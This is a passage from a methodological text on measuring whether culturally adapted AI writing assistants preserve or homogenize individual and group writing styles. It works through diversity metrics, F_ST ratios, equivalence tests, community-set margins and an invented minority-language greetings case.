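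This measure doesn't account for how similar the forms are, so "Dear Sir" differs from "Respected Sir" as much as from "Hey". It also depends heavily on the amount of text, because chance differences between two writers with identical habits shrink as the counts grow. With 11 forms, chance alone gives a divergence of about 0.036 at 100 occurrences per writer and about 0.018 at 200. An assistant that doubles the length of people's emails therefore makes the writers look more alike even if it doesn't affect their style. Cutting all texts to the same length removes this effect, and comparing two halves of each writer's own text shows how much divergence chance still produces.

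### Effective numbers and rare forms

An effective number expresses variety as the number of equally common forms that would be just as diverse. M. O. Hill described a family of such numbers in the journal *Ecology* in 1973, and ecologists use them to count species. For forms with shares pᵢ, the Hill number of order a is

D_a = (Σ pᵢᵃ)^(1/(1 − a))

Order 0 counts the forms. At order 1, the formula becomes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), and at order 2 it is 1/Σpᵢ². Higher orders give less weight to rare forms.

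Suppose 60 of 100 writers choose Diwali without an assistant and four choose each of ten other festivals. With a measure against homogenization in place, 90 choose Diwali and one chooses each of the others. Both cases include 11 festivals, so a simple count would show no loss of variety. The effective number of festivals, however, falls from 4.9 to 1.7 at order 1 and from 2.7 to 1.2 at order 2.

Hill numbers require the evaluator to sort texts into categories. *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) points out that Hill numbers also assume the share of each category is known and ignore similarity between categories, so it extends a similarity-based score to the whole family of orders. Sample size matters most at order 0, because a larger sample turns up more rare forms. A festival that 1 percent of people would choose is missing from 37 percent of samples of 100 writers and from 74 percent of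 samples of 30. Longer texts also contain more forms per writer.

The similarity-based score is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng designed for data without categories. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n texts, with 1 on the diagonal. Let vᵢ be the eigenvalues of K/n, a set of numbers that sum to one and describe how much of the sample lies along each independent direction. The score is

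VS = exp(−Σ vᵢ ln vᵢ)

Two texts with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75. The score would be 1 if the texts were identical and 2 if they had nothing in common. When the 100 writers submit ten stock essays, their score falls from 100 to 10, while the average distance falls by only 9 percent.

Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise also gets a high Vendi score, so an evaluator has to check quality separately. In a writing study, an assistant that introduced random errors into people's emails could seem to increase variety. The score also depends on the similarity function and grows with the number of texts. If every pair of essays has a similarity of 0.5, 24 essays score 9.0 and 36 essays score 11.3. The Indian arms of the 2024 experiment had these sizes, so an evaluator who compared their scores directly could find a 25 percent rise even if the essays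 were equally similar in both arms. The evaluator can correct for this by repeatedly drawing 24 of the 36 writers at random and averaging the scores.

None of these measures is very sensitive to forms that only a few people use. If a phrase used by one writer in a hundred disappears, the average distance and the higher-order Hill numbers barely change, although in a small dialect such phrases may account for much of the difference between villages. Thejaswi and colleagues cite research in which models trained on other models' output lose the rarest parts of the original distribution. People's writing could lose rare forms in a similar way.

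The evaluator can test for this by listing the forms that are rare in one unassisted sample and checking how many reappear in the assisted texts. Many would fail to reappear in any new sample, so the count needs a comparison:

survival = share of rare forms that reappear with the assistant / share that reappear in a new unassisted sample

Suppose 40 phrases in the original sample were each used by only one writer. A second unassisted sample of the same size contains 20 of them, and the assisted texts contain 12. The raw survival rate is 12/40, or 0.3. Dividing that by the unassisted rate of 20/40, or 0.5, gives a corrected rate of 0.6. The arm without AI can supply the second sample, provided different people wrote the original one. The second sample and the assisted texts need the same number of writers, the same length and the same topics, since a phrase about lamps is unlikely to appear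 in an essay about food.

Topic affects all five measures. If more people in one arm write about Diwali, that arm's essays will be more alike even if each person's phrasing is just as individual. An evaluator can use Hill numbers to measure the variety of topics writers choose, then assign some writers the same topic and measure the distances between their texts. Text length also affects embedding measures, as Liu and Shu found with Reddit comments.

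### How much of the variety lies between groups

A population's total variety can rise because individuals differ more or because groups do. Suppose two equally large groups both use the same ten phrases, all equally often. The effective number of phrases is 10. After steering, each group uses only five phrases, and the two groups have none in common. By Friedman and Dieng's rule for completely dissimilar samples, the total is the effective number of groups times the effective number of phrases within each, or 2 × 5 = 10. The total is still 10, but the variety within each group has halved.

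Population geneticists have a statistic for separating these cases, the fixation index or F_ST. It is the share of all genetic variation that lies between populations:

F_ST = variance between groups / total variance

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, used this kind of statistic to compare the cultural traits as well as the genes of neighbouring groups. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, applied cultural F_ST to the World Values Survey, with 170,247 participants in 80 countries. Their method treats a survey question like a position in the genome and the possible answers like gene variants. According to *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, other researchers have applied the statistic to traditional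 songs and versions of a folktale, so it can be used for forms of expression as well as opinions.

*Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework*, a study of Californian winegrowing, explains that a high value means groups differ strongly while the members of each are relatively alike. Steering each group's writers toward a different expected form produces the same pattern.

In the politeness-marker example, the overall average is 5.5 and each group's average differs from it by 2.5, so the variance between groups is 2.5² = 6.25. The variance within groups is 3² = 9, which makes the total 15.25. The ratio of between-group to total variance is 6.25/15.25, or 0.41. The table gives the same calculation for several assistants.

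| Assistant | Group averages | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 and 3.0 | 9.00 | 6.25 | 15.25 | 0.41 |
| Default: pull 0.4, target 2 | 5.6 and 2.6 | 3.24 | 2.25 | 5.49 | 0.41 |
| Weaker pull: 0.1, target 2 | 7.4 and 2.9 | 7.29 | 5.06 | 12.35 | 0.41 |
| Steering: pull 0.4, targets 10 and 2 | 8.8 and 2.6 | 3.24 | 9.61 | 12.85 | 0.75 |
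| Steering: pull 0.4, targets 8 and 3 | 8.0 and 3.0 | 3.24 | 6.25 | 9.49 | 0.66 |

The default assistant reduces the total variance from 15.25 to 5.49. Weakening its pull raises the total to 12.35, and steering toward 10 and 2 raises it to 12.85, so steering is slightly better by total variety. But the ratio stays at 0.41 with the weaker pull and rises to 0.75 with steering, because all the variance that steering recovers lies between the groups. In the last row, the ratio still rises to 0.66 even though both targets match the groups' own averages.

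The ratio alone isn't enough, because it is also 0.41 with the default assistant. When one assistant pulls everyone equally toward one target, differences within and between groups shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and the loss shows only in the lower total variance. An evaluator therefore needs both the ratio and the total variance to return to their unassisted values. The evaluator still has to compare texts by the same person, because random targets can hide a loss of spread.

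A higher ratio also doesn't prove that the assistant has separate cultural targets. Suppose the target is 2 for everyone, but the pull is 0.1 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, perhaps because the second group accepts more suggestions. The group averages become 7.4 and 2.6, the average variance within the groups is 5.27, and the ratio rises to 0.52. The evaluator should estimate each group's pull from paired texts before attributing the rise to expected forms.

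### Calculating the ratio from real texts

For data that are not simple counts, Muthukrishna and colleagues give a version based on pairs:

F_ST = (H_T − H_g)/H_T

H_T is the average difference between two people drawn from the combined population, and H_g is the average difference between two people from the same group. For marker counts, the evaluator uses squared differences. The average squared difference is twice the variance, so H_T is 30.5 and H_g is 18, which again gives 0.41.

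The same calculation works for embeddings, because cosine distance is half the squared distance between embeddings of length one. Suppose essays have an average similarity of 0.50 within each group and 0.48 between groups. Then H_g is 0.50, H_T is 0.51 and the ratio is about 0.02. A ratio this small is expected when the thousands of numbers in an embedding mostly reflect what each person wrote about. The groups may still differ clearly on a few features, which is a reason to calculate the ratio for selected features as well.

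For continuous traits, Muthukrishna and colleagues also give a variance formula that divides the squared deviations of s groups by s − 1. With two groups, this doubles the variance between them. In the example, the unassisted ratio would be 0.82 and the steering ratio 1.5, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1. With only two groups, the evaluator should use the version based on pairs or divide by s.

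Unequal group sizes can also distort the ratio. If the first group supplied five times as many writers as the second and the evaluator pooled them all, the unassisted ratio would be 0.28 instead of 0.41. Giving each group equal weight avoids this. Small samples push the ratio up because two groups with the same true average will differ by chance. With 12 writers in each of two identical groups, the expected ratio is about 0.04. A permutation test on the group labels shows how large a ratio chance would produce.

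The ratio also depends on where the evaluator draws the group boundaries. Using World Values Survey data, Muthukrishna and colleagues found an F_ST of 0.093 between India and the United States. The average F_ST between pairs of regions was 0.11 within India and 0.01 within the United States. By this measure, two Indian regions differ more on average than India and the United States do.

An assistant with one target for all of India could therefore erase larger differences than the one it was built to protect. In a study that compares only "Indians" and "Americans", the loss of regional differences lowers the variance within India, and evaluators can't distinguish it from a loss of individual style. Evaluators with enough writers should also calculate the ratio between regions. If steering toward a national form is the cause, the ratio between countries should rise while the ratio between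 regions falls.

### When texts become easier to classify

Some evaluators train a program to guess a writer's culture from a text. If an ordinary assistant makes the guesses less accurate, a new one should bring accuracy back to its level on unassisted texts. Accuracy above that level is a warning sign that the new assistant may be steering writers toward expected cultural forms.

Classifier accuracy works as a measure of distance between cultures. In *Machine Learning Culture*, classifiers distinguished members of 59 other cultures from Americans, and their accuracy correlated at 0.76 with the cultural fixation index, which also measures cultural distance. If assisted texts are easier to classify than unassisted ones, the assistant has moved the groups apart, made the members of each more alike, or both.

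In the politeness example, suppose a classifier assigns every email with more than 5.5 markers to the first group and every other email to the second. If the scores are normally distributed, it classifies 80 percent of unassisted emails correctly, but it misclassifies the 20 in 100 members of the first group who naturally use fewer than 5.5 markers. Its accuracy falls to 73 percent with the default assistant and returns to 80 percent with the weaker pull. With targets of 10 and 2, accuracy rises to 96 percent, and only 3 in 100 members of the first group still write below the threshold. The others who used to write below it are now easier to recognize as members because they no longer write in their own way.

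Accuracy rises even if the targets are right on average. With targets of 8 and 3, the same classifier reaches 92 percent accuracy. Exaggeration in this sense includes cases where no individual text is a caricature but the group has become too typical.

The classifier should learn only from unassisted texts. If trained on assisted texts, it could learn to recognize the assistant's cultural setting, for example from a stock phrase that only the Indian version suggests. It would also miss the default assistant's effect in this example, because when every difference shrinks by 40 percent, a new threshold between the two groups still classifies 80 percent of the emails correctly.

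Longer texts give a classifier more evidence, so the evaluator should trim all texts to the same length before comparing accuracy. Accuracy that starts high has little room to rise. In *Machine Learning Culture*, average accuracy against the United States was already 95.5 percent. The evaluator can then compare the probabilities the classifier assigns, which may rise from 0.95 to 0.999 while the number of correct guesses hardly changes.

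### Choosing what to measure

Every measure in this section depends on the features the evaluator supplies. Embeddings don't require a list of forms, but they capture what their developers trained them to capture. Su and colleagues found that an embedding model built for style could not detect differences in topic. Average pairwise distance detected variety reasonably well with one model built for meaning and poorly with another.

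An embedding model may give "I'm not going" and "I ain't going" nearly identical embeddings because they mean the same thing, so replacing one dialect with the other would cause no measurable loss of variety. If a language was rare in the model's training data, the model may give all texts in it similar embeddings because it detects few of the differences between them. Texts that the assistant has moved toward a dominant language may then seem more varied simply because the model represents that language better.

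Evaluators can check an embedding model on texts whose variety they already know. Following the logic of Su and colleagues' benchmark, they can build sets of unassisted texts by writers from one, two, four and eight villages, with the same number of texts and topics in each set. If the measure doesn't rank sets from more villages as more varied, it won't reliably detect the loss of differences between villages. Evaluators can also ask native speakers to rewrite a few texts in another dialect without changing the content, to see how far dialect alone moves the embedding.

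A hand-made list of markers lets anyone see what the evaluator counted. It leaves out everything else, so an evaluator using a list that a model helped write may detect steering toward the forms the model expects but miss the loss of others.

Forms named by members of the group fill some of this gap. The evaluator can ask people from different regions, generations and backgrounds which greetings, sayings, spellings and ways of refusing they use, and which they associate with other members. People may name stereotypes of their own culture, so the evaluator should check each form against texts written without AI assistance. Forms that only some members use are the most useful. A form that 98 percent of members use has a variance of 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a form that half of them use. The 98 percent form can show a difference between groups, but its use varies so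 little within the group that it can show almost no loss of variety there.

A study should therefore include some forms that distinguish the groups and others that vary inside each group. If it includes only the distinguishing forms, the ratio of variances will be high from the start. The ratio will still show a change between arms, but it won't be comparable with published values of F_ST. To combine several features, Muthukrishna and colleagues weight each answer by how much it varies overall, so a form that nearly everyone or nearly no one uses would get little weight. They also recalculated their distances thousands of times with randomly chosen subsets of the questions. An evaluator can do the same with the list of forms. If the ratio rises with the full list but not with most random halves of it, a few forms are responsible and the report should name them.

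### Where uniformity is harmless or wanted

Some differences between texts are not worth preserving. If one writer misspells a word and an assistant corrects it, the number of distinct forms falls by one. Thejaswi and colleagues point out that shared conventions can make writing clearer and reduce errors. An evaluator who counts all convergence as a loss will mark down an assistant for doing what people wanted.

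Jain and colleagues sort tasks for language models into eight categories by the kinds of difference that matter in each. A question with one correct answer should get the same answer every time. A mathematics problem should get the same solution, though the method can vary. An answer about history can vary in perspective but has to stay within the facts. Creative writing should vary in features such as tone, structure and point of view, and advice should vary in the views it offers. When the researchers used general methods to increase variety, such as a higher temperature, models gave about two different answers in five attempts at questions with only one correct answer.

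The category also affects which measure is suitable. When Jain and colleagues compared measures with human judgments, embedding distance had a correlation of 0.79 for creative writing but only 0.43 for questions with a single answer. A measure based on how well a program could compress the texts did worst on creative writing, at 0.19. Each category had only 15 pairs of responses, so these figures are rough.

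Their categories describe what a model answers, but the same reasoning applies to the parts of a text that a person writes with its help. In an email asking for leave, the dates have to be correct and the company may require a standard subject line, but writers differ in the greeting, the reason and the number of apologies. In instructions for taking a medicine, even the phrasing may need to be uniform, and a measure that varied it to suit the patient's culture could do harm. Hardly anything in an essay about a festival needs to be the same from one writer to the next.

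The evaluator can mark where each task requires uniformity, where uniformity makes no difference, and where variety matters. The diversity measures should cover only the parts where variety matters, and the parts that require uniformity need a separate check for accuracy. For example, a measure against homogenization that restored the variety of greetings in emails but introduced wrong dates would have failed, even though a single score for the whole email could have improved.

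Spelling in a minority language is a harder case. Speakers who want schoolbooks, dictionaries and search tools may welcome a common standard, while others see their local spelling as part of the dialect. An evaluator who treats every nonstandard spelling as an error will miss the loss of local spellings, but if every typing mistake counts as variety, an assistant that fixes mistakes will seem to homogenize. Speakers from several communities should decide which spellings are variants and which are errors before the evaluator analyzes any assisted texts. If they decide afterwards, a developer could dismiss any spelling that had disappeared as a mistake.

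## Reaching a verdict on a measure

A writing study with several arms and features produces so many results that a developer can usually find a favourable one. The evaluator should therefore decide, before seeing any data, which results will count as removal and which as steering.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* shows how much a verdict can depend on which result is chosen. In this experiment, 73 Indians and 76 Americans each wrote two short texts with suggestions from GPT-4o. Three of the four groups first saw a chart of the AI's values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. One group saw only the chart, another answered the same questions before seeing it, and the third saw their own answers next to the AI's.

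AI reliance fell from 0.364 without a chart to 0.238 with the chart alone, and it fell in both countries. The average similarity between essays also fell, from 0.531 to 0.462. But in the two groups that had answered the questions first, similarity rose above the no-chart level, to 0.581 and 0.596. The researchers had predicted a fall and used one-sided tests, which cannot detect a rise. The rises were roughly 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations, and the larger one is about the size of the fall that the researchers report as an increase in uniqueness.

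The fall in reliance is also less certain than it seems, because the test treats each person's two essays as independent. If each person relied on the AI equally in both essays, the t value would drop from 2.5 to about 1.8, below the researchers' threshold. Even if the fall is real, the experiment can't show whether the chart achieves removal, because nobody in it wrote without AI. The writers who saw only the chart may have come closer to their unassisted writing, or they may have tried so hard to be original that they overshot it.

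### A decision table

The verdict depends on four readings: how far the group's average lies from unassisted writing, how large the spread within the group is, how far the texts have moved toward the expected form, and how much of each person's individual style carries over. The last reading is the slope from paired texts, corrected for the noise in a single text. For each reading, the evaluator calculates a confidence interval and sets a margin, the largest departure from unassisted writing that counts as negligible. A reading is "within" if the whole interval lies inside the margin, "beyond" if it all lies outside, and "unclear" if it crosses the margin.

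| Verdict | Group average | Within-group spread | Movement toward the expected form | Carry-over of individual style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Within | Within | Within | Within |
| Steering | Within or beyond | Usually beyond (too small) | Beyond | Beyond, and no better than with the default assistant |
| Steering toward the group's own average | Within | Beyond (too small) | Cannot be calculated | Beyond |
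| Both at once | Within or beyond | Usually larger than with the default assistant | Beyond | Better than with the default assistant, but still beyond |
| No effect | Same as default | Same as default | Same as default | Same as default |
| Undecided | Any reading that the verdict needs is unclear, or the pattern is not listed | | | |

The table applies only if the default assistant itself has at least one reading beyond the margin. Otherwise there is no pressure to remove.

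Steering toward the group's own average needs its own row because, when the members' average and the model's coincide, there is no line between them. In that case, the wrong-culture arm of the five-arm design can show whether writers are following the cultural setting. "Both at once" describes a measure that weakens the pull and also gives it a cultural target. Each feature needs its own verdict because a measure can steer writers on one feature and not on another.

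Some patterns of results match no row in the table. For example, if the average and spread are within their margins but little individual style carries over, the assistant may be adding random variety. The evaluator should also report AI reliance next to the verdict, because an assistant fitted to the individual can pass all four readings.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

A significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Data from a small study often don't contradict it, even when the difference is large. In the example of politeness markers, the default assistant lowers a group's average from 8 to 5.6 per 100 words. About half of studies with ten writers per arm would find no significant difference, and a developer could cite any of them as evidence that the default assistant has no effect.

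In *AI Personalization Paradox*, 46 people wrote with either the ordinary or the personalized version of an assistant, and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.24). The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen user of the ordinary version was more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the personalized one about 60 percent of the time, counting ties as half. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 43 to 77 percent, so the two versions may have been equally satisfying, or the ordinary one may have been much better.

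An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption by presuming a difference at least as large as the margin, Δ, unless the data rule it out. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one against a difference of −Δ or lower and one against a difference of +Δ or higher. Both tests reject exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

Suppose the margin for politeness markers is 1 per 100 words, and a measure with a weak pull gives an average of 7.4 instead of 8. With 400 writers per arm, the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.93 to −0.27. This difference would be significant in an ordinary test, because the study is large enough to detect it. The equivalence test also succeeds, because the difference is almost certainly smaller than 1.

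The choice of margin can change the verdict. Baumler and colleagues found that people rated their edited AI drafts as no less representative of their style than their own writing. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.17 to 0.19, so the ratings are equivalent at a margin of 0.2 standard deviations but the result is inconclusive at 0.1. The comparison was exploratory and had no margin fixed in advance, so a reader can only say which margins it would satisfy.

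Demonstrating removal takes many writers. With a standard deviation of 3 markers and 80 percent power, showing that a measure with no effect on the average leaves it unchanged to within 1 marker takes about 154 writers per arm. Showing that the spread has stayed between 80 and 125 percent of its unassisted value takes about 173 per arm. The evaluator doesn't have to correct for running four tests, because all four must succeed to demonstrate removal. But if the tests are independent and each has 80 percent power, all four will succeed only 41 percent of the time. Each test needs about 95 percent power to bring the overall power to 80 percent.

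### Who should set the margin

Statistics can show whether a margin is achievable, but not how much change a community should accept in its writing. The developer and an evaluator with a small sample both have a reason to prefer a wide margin, so the people whose writing is at stake should choose the margin before anyone sees the results.

Few people have an opinion on a margin of one marker per 100 words, but they can judge examples. The evaluator can take 20 unassisted emails, change the greeting in one, two, four or eight of them, and ask members of the community how many changes it takes before the set no longer looks like their community's writing. Comparing two sets of unassisted emails shows how much sets differ by chance.

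Members may disagree about the margin, and those who use a rare form may want the narrowest margin for it. If they cannot compromise, the evaluator can report the smallest margin at which the measure would have passed, so that each reader can compare it with the margin they would accept.

### Five greetings in a minority language

In this invented case, speakers of a minority language open their emails with one of five greetings. The default assistant tends to suggest one translated from the majority language. The developer tests two measures. The "traditional setting" tells the model to use the community's traditional forms. With "delayed suggestions", the assistant makes no suggestions until the writer has finished the first line. The figures are percentages of emails, except in the last two rows.

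| | Unassisted | Default assistant | Traditional setting | Delayed suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional blessing | 30 | 10 | 70 | 28 |
| Translated greeting | 25 | 70 | 10 | 29 |
| Question about the family | 20 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Regional greeting | 15 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Short informal greeting | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Same greeting as in the writer's own unassisted email | 80 | 43 | 46 | 76 |
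| Effective number of greetings | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Carry-over of individual style | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.93 |

The effective number (here the order-2 version) measures the spread. For the group average, a useful distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two columns. This is the smallest share of emails whose greeting would have to change to turn one column into the other. This distance is 45 percent for the default assistant, 40 percent for the traditional setting and 4 percent for delayed suggestions.

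For carry-over, each writer's assisted email is compared with one she wrote alone. Some greetings will match by chance, so the formula subtracts the matches to expect if emails were paired at random:

carry-over = (matches with the assistant − chance matches) / (matches between two unassisted emails − chance matches)

Multiplying the two shares of each greeting and adding up the products gives the percentage of chance matches. With delayed suggestions, carry-over is (76 − 23)/(80 − 23), or 0.93. With the traditional setting, chance matches are 27 percent for the assisted emails and still about 23 percent for the unassisted ones, so carry-over is (46 − 27)/(80 − 23), or 0.33.

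The traditional setting steers writers toward an expected form. When the evaluator samples the model with the culture named, the model opens 90 percent of its emails with the blessing, so the blessing is an expected form. Its share among writers rose from 30 to 70 percent, two thirds of the way to the model's 90. Spread and carry-over are no better than with the default assistant, because the setting replaced one dominant greeting with another and left the three less common greetings as rare as they were. A developer could truthfully report that the translated greeting fell from 70 to 10 percent, but 25 percent of writers use that greeting on their own, so the setting also displaced it among people who would have chosen it.

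The verdict on delayed suggestions is removal, provided the intervals are narrow enough. Suppose members have set a margin of 10 percentage points for each greeting. The translated greeting changed most, rising by 4 points. With 200 writers per arm, the 90 percent interval runs from about −3 to 11 points, so the verdict would be undecided. With 400 per arm, it runs from about −1 to 9, and the greeting passes. The spread and carry-over need their own margins and intervals.

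A community may not have 800 people willing to take part. If each person writes both with and without the assistant, and 10 percent switch to the translated greeting while 6 percent switch away from it, about 160 people give the same precision. Steering is much easier to demonstrate. With only 30 writers per arm, the 40-point rise in the blessing has a 95 percent interval from about 17 to 63 points, entirely beyond the margin. A study of a small language can therefore often rule out removal but not confirm it.

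The favourable verdict requires carry-over. An assistant that ignored the writer and chose greetings at random in the community's proportions would reproduce the unassisted column exactly, with an effective number of 4.4. But only about 23 percent of its greetings would match the writer's own, and carry-over would be 0.

If the developer combines both ideas and offers traditional greetings less often, the shares might be 45, 19, 16, 12 and 8 percent. The effective number is 3.5 and, with 67 percent of greetings matching, carry-over is 0.75. Far more individual style survives than with the default assistant, but the blessing is still 15 points too common. If the intervals confirm this, the verdict is that the measure preserves individual style and also steers writers toward the expected cultural form.

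### What writers notice

Writers can report things that the four readings don't capture, such as whether a text feels like theirs. A study should collect ratings of both voice and ownership, because they measure different things.

Baumler and colleagues found that people's ratings of how well a text captured their style correlated with the automatic measure at only 0.24. That is enough to show that writers notice something, but too weak for their ratings to replace the measure. The writers also made edits that a count of common AI phrases would not have suggested: some switched to British spelling, and others added religious language to eulogies and condolence letters. Evaluators can learn from such edits which forms an assistant leaves out and which groups have to do extra work to restore them.

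*AI Personalization Paradox* asked participants about ownership. They read two opposing articles and wrote an argumentative essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. Suggestions for 22 participants drew on the full articles, while those for the other 24 drew only on passages each had highlighted. The researchers intended this second approach to give writers more control.

The personalized assistant had the opposite effect. AI text made up 92 percent of the essays written with it, compared with 71 percent in the other group. Its users made about 590 edits on average, compared with 1,850. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their sense of ownership at 3.7 and their sense of autonomy at 4.4, compared with 4.8 and 5.4 in the other group. They highlighted 45 percent of the articles, while the other group highlighted 5 percent, and the researchers conclude that highlighting had become a way of "feeding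 the AI" rather than of understanding the text. Users of the personalized version who highlighted more also felt less ownership.

The assistant adapted to what people had read and not to their style or culture, and nobody wrote without AI, so the study can't show whether a culture-fitted assistant would have the same effect. But it gives a reason to test this, because people may accept more suggestions when they seem more relevant, and any error in the assistant's cultural target would then matter more. Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, interviewed 19 professional writers about a similar trade-off. According to the summary in *AI Personalization Paradox*, the writers generally preferred personalized help but worried that it would make them rely on AI too much.

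People who see their own dialect imitated can be much more critical. Basoah and Cunningham asked 13 Black Americans to spend three minutes writing a message to a close friend in their natural style. ChatGPT then continued it, with instructions to keep the writer's tone and vernacular. One participant gave the result an "A for effort", although it did not sound like her. Another said it seemed to draw on "old 70's movies" with Black characters and objected that it was "making a lot of assumptions". Others wanted tools to support African American Vernacular English, and some thought the dialect should stay within the community.

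The study is small, and the researchers recruited largely through their own networks, so it doesn't show how common each view is. Its procedure is still useful for an evaluation because the participants had just written the text the model was imitating. They could compare the imitation with their own style instead of with a general idea of how Black Americans write.

### What readers notice, and what they may reward

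The evaluator can also show members of the community pairs of texts, one assisted and one unassisted, and ask them to identify the unassisted one. If they are right about half the time, they can't tell the two apart. Showing that the true rate lies between 45 and 55 percent takes about 860 independent choices, and more if each reader judges several pairs.

The result depends on who the readers are. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compare human and AI excerpts. When researchers had only prompted the AI, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for style and quality. The general readers showed no significant preference on style and favoured the AI excerpts on quality. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that preferences varied with the audience.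 In one of its four story collections, literary critics chose the AI text only 13 percent of the time.

The general readers also hardly agreed with one another about style. Their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 among the trained readers. If readers choose almost at random, any two kinds of text will seem equivalent. A blind test therefore needs pairs with a known difference, such as default-assistant texts against unassisted ones. If readers can't tell those apart, their failure to distinguish the new assistant's texts is little evidence that the texts are equivalent.

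The wording of the question matters even more. People asked which text sounds more like their culture may choose the more typical one, and stereotyped forms are typical by design. Suppose readers of the emails above always pick the one with the traditional blessing, and choose at random when both or neither have it. They would pick an email written with the traditional setting over a member's unassisted email 70 percent of the time, and one written with delayed suggestions 49 percent of the time. From the 70 percent figure, the developer could report that the community finds emails written with the assistant more authentic than those its members write alone.

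Crude stereotypes are easier to spot. *GenAI*, an essay on linguistic justice, describes ChatGPT's attempt at Black English as like "someone making fun of" the dialect. But when Sandoval and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, gave models suitable prompts and examples, Black American participants rated the output about as authentic as transcripts of Black American speech. A good rating shows that a member of the community could have written a text, but it can't show that the particular writer would have written it, or that a hundred such texts would be as varied as texts by a hundred people.

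Readers can judge variety if they see sets of texts instead of single ones. The evaluator might show them ten emails by ten people using the assistant next to ten by people writing alone, and ask which set is unassisted. If seven of the ten emails in a set contained a blessing, readers would notice the repetition, even though each email looks natural by itself. The readers should come from different parts of the community, as should any judges of a minority language.

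### Members who want different things

Unassisted writing is a poor standard for someone who is still learning the language. A learner may open every email with the translated greeting because she knows no other, so an assistant that teaches her the blessing has given her something she wanted. The evaluator should analyze learners separately and check what they know afterwards. A learner has more choice than before if she can use all five greetings and knows who uses each, but if she knows only the blessing, she has learned just the model's version of how people use the language.

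If a community has adopted a common spelling, an assistant that moves people toward it is doing what the community asked. Before the study, the evaluator should record which features the community's decision covers and who took part in it, since a decision on spelling doesn't extend to greetings. The spelling the model suggests as standard may also differ from the one the community adopted.

Other members prefer the dominant style, at least sometimes. Several participants in the study by Basoah and Cunningham valued tools that made their writing seem more professional, and one said such help could get a person's "foot through the door". Participants in the study by Sandoval and colleagues wanted models to use mainstream American English by default in formal settings and were more interested in African American English in informal ones. Speakers of African American English preferred the standard-English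 chatbot in the experiment by Basoah and colleagues. A measure based on the assumption that every member wants the community's distinctive forms would override many of these people's preferences. In the greetings case, it would take the translated greeting away from at least 15 of every 100 writers.

An average can hide opposite effects on different members of a group. Suppose half of the writers are older and rural, and 50 percent of them use the blessing. The other half are young and urban, and 10 percent of them use it. If a measure brings both halves to 30 percent, the overall share is the same as without assistance. But the young writers now use the blessing three times as often as they would on their own, and the older writers use it 40 percent less often.

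Changes in small subgroups are even easier to miss. If diaspora writers make up a tenth of the sample, a change of 20 points among them moves the overall share by only 2. With 40 diaspora writers in each arm, and a greeting that about 30 percent of them use, the 90 percent interval for the difference between arms extends 17 points in either direction, so a margin of 10 points can't be tested. The evaluator should name the important subgroups in advance and give each its own verdict, even if it is "undecided", rather than apply a favourable result for the whole community to them.

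### Whether endorsed movement is legitimate

If writers approve of the forms an assistant has led them to, that is a good reason to accept the change. People have long learned to write from phrasebooks, teachers and other people's letters, and few people treat a first unaided draft as the only authentic one. That draft may itself reflect earlier pressures, such as a school's disapproval of dialect. In the study by Baumler and colleagues, 58 of the 81 participants said after the experiment that they would rather edit an AI draft than write alone when personal style matters.

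The case against relying on writers' approval is that people readily approve a text when they see only one option. Writers who never saw the regional greeting haven't rejected it. Others may approve because they lack alternatives. Some participants in Basoah and Cunningham's study felt compelled to accept corrections they disliked because the available tools offered little else. A job applicant may approve a style that helps her past a prejudiced reader, even though she might not choose it freely. Each writer also approves only her own text, but the loss of variety affects everyone who reads or learns the language.

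The evaluator can test part of this disagreement. After people have written with the traditional setting, the evaluator can show them all five greetings in random order and ask which they would use in that email. If about 70 percent still choose the blessing, they endorse the change even after seeing the alternatives. If only 30 percent do, the same share as in the arm without AI, most of the increase came from the suggestion. Asking again some weeks later would show whether the preference lasts, though regular use of the assistant may have helped form it.

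Endorsement of this kind is a good reason to let a writer keep the setting, but the verdict is still steering rather than removal. The evaluator should report both the verdict and the endorsement, for example "steering, endorsed by 65 percent of users when shown the alternatives", with separate figures for each subgroup. The other 35 percent have not agreed to the setting, and the majority can't agree for them, so a traditional setting that people turn on themselves is much easier to justify than one that the developer turns on for everyone who writes in the language.
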